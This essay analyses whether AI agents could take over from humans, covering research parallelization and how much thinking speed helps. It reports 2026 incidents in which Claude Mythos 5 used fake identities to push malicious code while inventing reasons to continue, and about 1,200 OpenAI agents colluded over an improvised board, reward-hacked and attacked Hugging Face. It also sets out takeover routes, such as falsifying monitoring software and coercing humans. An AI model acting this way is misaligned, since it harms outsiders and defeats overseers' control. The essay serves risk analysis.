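*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that the usual growth models don't fully account for the limits on doing research in parallel. They allow for diminishing returns but assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Davidson and Houlden's model of software feedback makes the same assumption. If every doubling makes progress 1.23 times as fast, a million times as many researchers make it about 63 times as fast, and with enough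 researchers it could reach any speed.

Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and the software that lets Anthropic's agents work in teams. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

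Once AI has automated research, the outcome depends on how fast this technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. It improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour. The conventional models are then right, including those that predict an explosion.
2. It improves more slowly than the supply of labour, but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
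3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the rate of growth, but progress doesn't go on accelerating.

AI research faces the same limits. Training a model involves calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. This should be easier for agents than for people, because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of a current model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

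His argument establishes that a ceiling exists but not how high it is. If today's tools could keep ten million agents usefully busy, the ceiling would hardly matter for the populations in question. To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the effect of problems getting harder as research advances. The experiment would show at what population size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

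Crowding affects whether it is better to buy more agents or faster ones. At OpenAI's prices, 1,000 standard agents cost about as much as 21 agents that run eight times as fast. If the work splits perfectly, the 21 fast agents get only about a sixth as much done. But if each doubling of the workforce makes progress 1.23 times as fast, and the work is all thinking, they make about 2.5 times as much progress as the 1,000 standard agents.

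### 1.8 million years of work

The 2023 forecast for language models in 2030 predicted that 1.8 million copies, each running at five times human speed, would do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Hadshar's *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* estimates that, because copies can work around the clock, it would take around 40 million people working normal hours to do as much in the same time. That is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, and nearly as many people as the German labour force.

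Readers of the post pointed out that some work needs one long line of thought, and that some has to wait for experiments. In 2.4 months, a copy running at five times human speed gets one year of thinking. The forecast's 1.8 million years are separate years of this kind, done in parallel. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A copy five times as fast would need about seventeen months, and other copies could shorten this only by finding parts of the proof to do separately. Hadshar replied that people often say some mathematics requires serial thinking, but was unsure how much of a limit to expect from this.

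### The slow company

A thought experiment about AI research gives a reason to expect more from speed. It compares two AI companies. The first is an ordinary company with 4,000 staff and a year to work. The second has only 800 staff, none of them better than today's average researcher, and just one week, but it has enough extra chips to do the same total amount of computation. It seems obvious that the second company would achieve much less. The researcher who devised the comparison guessed that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the second company's progress.

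The automated company in this thought experiment has 200,000 researchers, each as good as the best people in the field and thinking 50 times as fast. Its speed advantage over the ordinary company is the same as the ordinary company's over the slow one, and its advantage in numbers is larger. So anyone who thinks the slow company would be severely held back should expect the automated one to make progress at least ten times as fast as today's companies. The researcher's best guess was that it would be twenty times as fast.

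The reasoning relies on symmetry. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than people would be wrong to conclude that faster thinking would gain them little because experiments were the bottleneck. People likewise have no special reason to believe that extra speed stops being useful at exactly the human level.

A critic replied that the slow company is behind partly because existing methods suit companies with plenty of time. A normal large training run takes longer than a week, so the slow company couldn't finish one. If AI research had always worked under such limits, training runs would be more parallel and might finish in a day. The slow company would still be behind, but by much less, and the tenfold guess would be lower.

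Neither side can settle the dispute, because nobody has run a company like either of the imaginary ones. The comparison is more convincing about speed than about numbers, because a thousand research groups working in parallel may find only twenty different ideas between them.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about a similar scenario with five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each person at their company. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional hardware.

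The researchers first considered a real project of their own and how much sooner the copies would have finished it. Then they estimated how fast the whole field would move with 900 times as much mental labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace. Davidson and Houlden give a similar range for the same workforce, 2 to 32 times.

Most of the five researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already queuing for chips. But the researchers also described how the copies could learn more from the same chips, by catching subtle bugs, stopping failing experiments early and reading the entire research literature. Small experiments would benefit most, because they often take longer to code than to run. However, a method that fails on a small model sometimes works on a large one. One researcher gave the example of training on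 human feedback, which may not improve GPT-2 but does improve GPT-3.

If speed alone mattered, then by the formula above, an estimated twofold gain from thinking 30 times faster would mean that thinking takes up about 52% of research time, and a twentyfold gain would mean about 98%. So the five disagreed, in effect, about whether waiting takes up about half of AI research time or almost none.

The sample was only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The bottom of their range already looks too low, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, while human researchers still work at the company.

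### Programmers with AI tools

Software is the best place to look for actual results, because AI has changed programming more than any other job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, the latest being agents that work on their own.

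| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues blame the human work in between, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The number measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all, as with left and right shoes. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

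output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the AI input raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26%. The equal weights on AI and human effort are just for illustration, and software passes through several such stages in a row.

Users are another limit. The number of new apps rose across major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them. We can't tell which from the study, which also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

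Output per developer nearly doubled at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Conditions were almost ideal, with no limits on staff use of AI tools, yet the company came close to the target only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The study compared developers with their own earlier output, but they chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

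Each reviewer at the company ended up with about twice as many changes to check. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same.

The bottleneck at this company, human approval, eased because people stopped insisting on it. Unlike the week a cell culture needs to grow, human approval slows agents only while humans require it and agents submit to it. Agents acting in secret would skip it, although they would also lose the benefit of reviewers catching their mistakes. The modest rise in releases is therefore good evidence about what agents add to human organisations in 2026, but weak evidence about what human-level agents could do by themselves.

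### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Laboratory science has more of the limits that nobody can waive. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. In a 42-hour week, that saving would let them do about a fifth more work.

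Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

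As the backlog grows, the value shifts from adding ideas to choosing well among existing ones. Choosing is also mental work, so agents that were good at it could get more out of the same laboratories. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a selection problem, in which agents should weigh how plausible a hypothesis is, what it costs to test and how much uncertainty a result would remove. So far, scientists mostly use AI for other things. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

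Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could speed up discovery. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026), the model predicts that today's AI, if widely adopted, would roughly double scientific output in computing and multiply it by 1.41 in chemistry. If AI could do every non-physical step, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. The model assumes a constant research budget and doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

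Robots could do some of the physical work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far handle only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Robots also can't make a mouse age faster. In medicine, agents can propose many new molecules, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that testing them in experiments is still slow and expensive.

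### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need laboratory experiments. Their main input is thought, and a computer can check a finished proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first for this reason. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Claude helped to find, fits that prediction. Nothing comparable has happened in drug discovery, where AI companies have also been trying for years.

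When attempts can be checked quickly, having many agents can make up for each one being unreliable. Suppose agents find a valid proof in one attempt out of a thousand. A mathematician who needs a day to check each attempt would take nearly three years to check them all, while a computer that needs a minute for each would take less than 17 hours, and nobody would have to read the 999 failures. The agents also hardly need to coordinate, as long as they don't all try the same approach.

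A theorem rarely brings anyone power, but some things that do bring power can also be checked quickly. An attacker looking for a flaw in a widely used program can run a copy of it and see at once whether an attack works. Radar Digital reported in November 2026 that OpenAI generated 948 exploits that gain full control of Linux in a test that cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,300 per exploit, although some may use the same flaw.

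### Which kinds of power depend on thinking

Premise 2 assumes that speed and numbers help equally with research, wealth and strategy. The evidence suggests that how much they help depends on what each of these requires besides thought.

| Source of power | What it requires besides thinking | What fast, numerous agents could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | A copy of the software, or access to the target | A very large advantage over human defenders |
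| Better AI software | Computing power for experiments | Perhaps 2 to 20 times the usual pace |
| Trading and online business | Capital, customers and slower competitors | Much against people, little against equally fast agents |
| New drugs and materials | Laboratories, trials and time | Better choices of what to test, and a few times the output |
| Weapons, robots and power stations | Mines, factories and construction | Better designs and plans, but little extra output at first |
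| Public office, command and alliances | Other people's consent | Better arguments and offers, which people can refuse |

The estimates for AI software and laboratory science come from the interviews and Anthropic's model. The other rows are judgments based on how each activity works.

Strategy falls into more than one row. Agents that think 50 times as fast as their opponents can consider far more plans before each move. But a plan also depends on facts that nobody can work out by thinking, such as whether a general will obey an order. Agents, like people, have to act and wait for the response to learn such facts.

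Consent can be quick to obtain, because a minister can hand over authority in a minute, whereas a factory takes months to build whatever anyone wants. Numbers help AI agents win consent, since a million agents can hold a million separate conversations with little coordination. Speed helps less, because the other person still reads and decides at human pace. Grace's point that power comes from societies applies most strongly to consent, because an office or a command gives someone power only while other people recognise it.

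Agents could use the first kinds of power to obtain the others. Money from trading can pay for a laboratory, and stolen passwords can give agents control of an existing factory, which avoids the years needed to build one. How much power they gained this way would depend on whether they worked together and whether the people who run laboratories and factories noticed in time.

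## Whether the agents would act together and seek power

Fast, numerous agents could have every advantage they need to take over and still do only the work people give them. A takeover also requires that agents try to gain power over humans (premise 4) and that enough of them do so together (premise 3). The debate about both premises was long almost entirely theoretical. Since July 2026 there has also been evidence from AI agents that attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people.

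### Why power helps with most goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things help with almost any goal, including getting money and other resources, avoiding shutdown, and improving oneself. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that only wants to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. So an agent can have a reason to want power without valuing it for its own sake or disliking people.

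An agent can also end up with a bad goal without anyone intending it. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a score and changes to score higher. The score may reward the wrong thing. One system that earned points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. A system may also learn a goal that suits only its training. Another system learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. People might also order an agent to gain power.

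Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, objects that safety depends on the goals agents actually have, not on what would be useful for most possible goals. Human intentions and training methods greatly narrow the range of goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and might give up those that made no ethical sense. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals in this way. People are a fair comparison for human-level agents, but most people never try to rule others.

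### What a takeover would cost an agent

Grace accepts that almost any goal gives whoever holds it some reason to want to rule the universe. She would like a good romance, for example, and ruling the universe would probably help if it took no effort. But taking over the universe is so hard, and would take so many resources, that it would be a ridiculous way to pursue romance or almost any other human goal. It may be easier for AI systems. The argument for takeover works only if it is so much easier that this absurd plan becomes the best one available, and Grace sees that as an unanswered quantitative question.

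A simple comparison shows which quantities matter. Let *W* be how well the agent's goal turns out if it seizes power, *F* how well it turns out if the attempt fails, and *B* how well it turns out if the agent behaves. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth making when:

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

or, put another way, when *p* > (*B* − *F*) ÷ (*W* − *F*)

In the table, success is worth 100. A failure worth 0 leaves the agent with nothing, and a failure worth −100 leaves its goal worse off than if the agent had never existed, perhaps because people destroy what it cares about.

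| What the agent gets by behaving | Chance of success needed if failure is worth 0 | Chance of success needed if failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 1% | 51% |

Grace is in the top row for most of her goals, with a chance of success close to zero. An agent that expects its owner to delete it tomorrow may be in the bottom row. It gains almost nothing by behaving and has little to lose by failing, so a 1% chance of success could be enough for it to try. Letting agents earn and trade is one way to move them up the table.

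Short-term goals also make a takeover attempt less attractive. In Grace's example, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess. Suppose a takeover would take three years, and an agent values a result half as much for every year it has to wait. Success is then worth 12.5 instead of 100. If the agent can get 10 today by behaving, and failure is worth 0, the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt rises from 10% to 80%. Grace thinks there may be little commercial reason to train agents with very long-term goals, because people themselves rarely plan a hundred years ahead. But a takeover by fast agents might not take a hundred years, and companies do plan five or ten years ahead.

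Grace also doubts that agents would make this kind of calculation at all. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees without looking for every possible way to get there, and she thinks much cleverer systems could be similar. Such a system might work hard to make Walmart profitable, using strategic plans and business forecasts, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, so they may prefer predictable agents too.

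However, an agent can gain power without deciding whether to take over the world. Suppose it has a 20% chance of finishing today's task by permitted means. If it first breaks into another computer, there is a 10% risk that someone catches it and stops the work, but otherwise its chance of finishing is 60%. That makes its overall chance 54%, so it does better by breaking in, even though its goal doesn't extend past today. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about choices like this one.

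### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

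In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought everyone involved was part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the case with simulated tools, restarting the model from a summary of its own work just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 carried on attacking in all 25 runs,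 although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

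The model tried to gain power over the maintainer, which is power-seeking in a small way. But it did so to finish one exercise, and UK AISI's explanation doesn't involve any larger ambition. The exercise was also unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because it was very hard and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

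Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
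| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mainly because it saw practical difficulties, so its good record may reflect its chance of success more than its goals. A more capable model with the same tendencies would meet fewer difficulties. This fits the rise in attacks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, though, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.

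Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. This uncertainty makes premise 4 harder to judge, because a well-trained agent and one waiting for a better moment would both behave well during tests.

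Serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other times Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of training and evaluations, and found nothing else as severe. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, and the larger one relied on Claude to review the transcripts that looked suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues add that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of those incidents, because the model's own reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

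Another study looked for something closer to a long-term plan, since an agent that wanted power later would have reason to sabotage research into controlling AI. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case, though two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the work. Those two could also distinguish a test from real use when asked. All the models named are older than the ones in the July exercise.

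### One model, many owners

Even if some agents wanted power, they would have to find each other and agree on what to do. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that spreading AI among many companies and governments wouldn't create a protective balance of power if the agents were willing to coordinate against people. In that case, he argued, only the total number and resources of AI systems and humans would matter. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the agents would be willing to coordinate, which still has to be shown to support premise 3.

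The best reason to expect the agents to act together is that millions of instances may come from the same trained model. They would share its flaws, and each could predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. This could also make a conspiracy easier to keep secret than it is among humans. If a thousand people join a plot and each has an independent 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.004%. If a thousand copies with the same 1% risk always made the same decision, the chance would be 99%.

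Real copies don't always make the same decision. In the replays where Mythos 5 was told not to attack, 22 of the 25 runs stopped and three went on, though all had started from the same text. Agents at work differ much more than those runs did, since each has its own instructions, documents and history. A plot among copies would still leak, though probably less than one among strangers.

Copies of a model can also have the same character but different goals, just as identical twins who want the same job are rivals. If the model's goal is about the world, such as making more paperclips, all its copies share that goal, but if each copy's goal is to complete *its own* task, one may be defending a network that another is attacking. Agents from different developers don't share their training either, and their owners may be competitors or enemies.

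Expectations matter too, because the chance of success depends on how many agents join. Suppose an agent gets 50 by behaving, 100 if a takeover succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose also that an attempt has a 1% chance of success if the agent acts alone and a 70% chance if most copies join in. The agent should join only if it is at least 71% sure that the others will. Below that, every agent behaves, including those that would like to rebel. Once they expect others to join, they may switch suddenly, as people do in revolutions, to which Karnofsky compares a takeover. A long period of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the agents will continue to behave.

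### What 1,200 agents did with a message board

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation between AI agents also happened in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and meant them to work separately. Some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a system that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

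The agents organised themselves and together reached goals that none could have reached alone. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed parts of their work further down. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this organiser. The agents also developed signals for pausing or vetoing a plan. Some risked failing their own exercise to run experiments whose results would help the group.

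So agents with separate tasks can cooperate on a large scale without being told to, sometimes to their own disadvantage. But these agents had an unusually strong common interest. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model that tried them, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among these. The agents believed that one automatic scorer would judge them all, so a way to fool it would help everyone. They had no political aim, and their cooperation was more like that of students who share a way to cheat in an exam.

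The agents were not always united. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work. Some left when they saw what the group was doing, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Most of the activity came from one model, so sharing a model didn't make the agents agree about right and wrong.

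One agent recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and stopped. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and it did. If agents take orders from each other this easily, a few with a dangerous goal could lead many that don't share it, so premise 3 may not require a common goal. But the same weakness would let people, or agents working for them, mislead the group.

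We can't infer from the figure of 1,200 out of tens of thousands how many agents would have been willing to join, because many never came across the board. The incident wasn't designed as an experiment, so there is no comparison group. The models involved all belonged to OpenAI, so we don't know whether agents from rival developers would work together. METR also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the records. UK AISI saw a small example of the same behaviour in its July test. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

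OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorised communication came from training agents to work in teams. If so, the habit will be hard to avoid, since companies want agents that cooperate well.

### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to get a better score. OpenAI calls this reward hacking: getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It found that elaborate attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced them. During the incident, most of the agents already had the right answer to their exercise, but they kept going for days because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

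An agent that wants a high score has a reason to control whatever decides the score. Some of the agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began to collect passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behavior. By 19 July, agents had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

This is still far from ruling people. A high score on one exercise is a short-term goal, and getting it takes far less effort than taking over the world. Each agent also has its own score, so their alliance might end as soon as they found a trick that worked. A score-seeking agent would want lasting power over humans only if it cared about scores far in the future, or about making sure that nobody could ever correct the scorer. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. The attack is good evidence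 that agents will take power they need for a task, but weak evidence that they want to keep it.

The setting also makes a large difference. OpenAI later found that a model could compromise computer systems over a hundred times less often in ExploitGym exercises when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Agents in ordinary use are therefore probably much less dangerous than the July incidents suggest.

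Even if only one agent in 100,000 tried to gain power it shouldn't have, though, a population of 100 million would contain a thousand such agents, more than attacked Hugging Face. Most would be working on unrelated tasks for different owners, with no reason to know that the others existed. They would be much more dangerous if they found a way to communicate, as the agents at OpenAI did within hours of starting work.

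## Whether humans and their institutions could resist

Premise 5 is that people, institutions and loyal AI systems would fail to stop AI agents that seek power and find one another. People who doubt this usually argue that AI agents have no bodies, that owners can switch off the agents' servers, that there would be warnings, and that other AI systems would fight on the human side. All four are reasonable objections today, but they depend on conditions that could change.

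### Agents without bodies

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky responds to the first point by arguing that agents could operate machines remotely and recruit human helpers, for example by telling them that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its allies better.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel that agents attempting an early takeover would favour methods that need knowledge more than equipment, such as theft. The North Korean government steals money online, even though Shulman considers its abilities puny beside those of the United States or China. Agents could use stolen money to hire people who don't know whom they are working for.

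But he adds that nobody builds a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. To build one, agents might need a government as an ally, perhaps one that has fallen behind in AI and would provide buildings and workers in return for technology. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help AI systems build robots. Shulman replied that each government might fear that a rival would take the deal if it refused.

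Human helpers can do physical work for AI agents that lack bodies, but they also make a plot more likely to fail. A hired worker can talk to the police, and an allied government can seize the servers it is sheltering. Until robots can do most physical work, agents have to keep many people either unaware of the plot or content to go along with it.

### Switching off the servers

Shulman accepts that servers are a real weakness for AI agents. The largest data centres are few and easy to find, and a very large model is too big to hide on a gaming computer. If a model takes up 80 terabytes and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, a single copy needs 1,000 chips. Agents could make smaller, somewhat less capable versions of themselves. He expects a takeover to begin in secret if possible, because the agents would be most vulnerable at the start.

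Secrecy is possible because people use software to supervise AI. Agents that broke into the computers running that software could make its reports look normal, so nobody would see a reason to use the off switch, even though it would still work. Shulman thinks people could lose control at this point without noticing, and might go on building data centres and robots for agents that were no longer on their side.

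If people did find out, the agents might already be able to threaten to kill large numbers of people if anyone attacked their servers. Karnofsky expects people to hesitate to attack a well-defended AI base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Switching agents off becomes much harder once they have spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three things the United States could do alone in that case.

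- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out pulses that damage electronics. Each would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings might shield the computers inside, while power grids could suffer enormous damage. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.
- **Shutting down the internet** would disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't work completely, because data can take so many routes.
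- **Specialised AI programs** could hunt for the hostile system, but nobody knows whether they would work, and they might escape control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is reliable, which makes prevention and planning more important. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Those are far more practical while the agents are still in a few known places.

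To resist an attack, people also have to know who or what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that current capabilities wouldn't be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

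Even a perfect off switch becomes more disruptive to use as people rely more on agents. A bank that uses agents for 5% of its work can manage without them for a month, but one that uses them for 95% may be unable to make payments the next morning.

### Warnings

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, since revolutions have them too and still break out quickly.

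Shulman gives a reason to expect more from warnings. Developers can give a model many fake opportunities to misbehave and reward it for describing the circumstances in which a copy of itself would misbehave. A plotting model would have to keep producing work that its evaluators rated highly, including plans for stopping AI rebellions. No human conspiracy has faced such pressure. This is partly why, despite describing many routes to takeover, he put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five in 2023. His estimate also covers systems far more capable than people.

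Institutions' response to warnings was tested in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

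Governments reacted slowly to the warnings. The agents at OpenAI organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face in July, about five months before the planned investigations. Developers moved faster than governments, since Anthropic's later models behaved far better than Mythos 5, at least in tests.

### AI on the human side

If many companies and governments have powerful agents, it seems no single group could defeat all the others. As Karnofsky argued, this balance of power fails if the agents are willing to act together against people (premise 3), so AI that defends people helps only if it doesn't join the other agents. Shulman notes that many safety schemes use one AI system to police another. These schemes fail if the policing system also aims for a takeover and sees a chance to join in.

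Even if AI agents have many different owners, they may not defend people independently, because many of them may run the same model. If a hundred governments rely on one model, their defences may all fail together. Suppose three models account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's agents, and thousands of companies and governments use each of them. If every agent running the most common model turned against people and the rest stayed loyal, the two sides would be equal in number. If the agents running the second model took neither side, the attackers would outnumber the defenders by five to two.

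The copies of a model are unlikely to all turn against humans at once, since copies of Mythos 5 made different choices even when they started from the same text. If only 1% of each model's agents turned, the loyal ones would outnumber them by 99 to 1, and the attackers would need surprise or much better access to important systems to win. Using independent models with different training makes a loyal majority more likely.

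### Attack and defence in software

Shulman puts cyberattacks ahead of other routes to power because computer security is much worse than physical security and people control AI through computers. AI has already changed the contest between attackers and defenders, as the figures for 2026 show.

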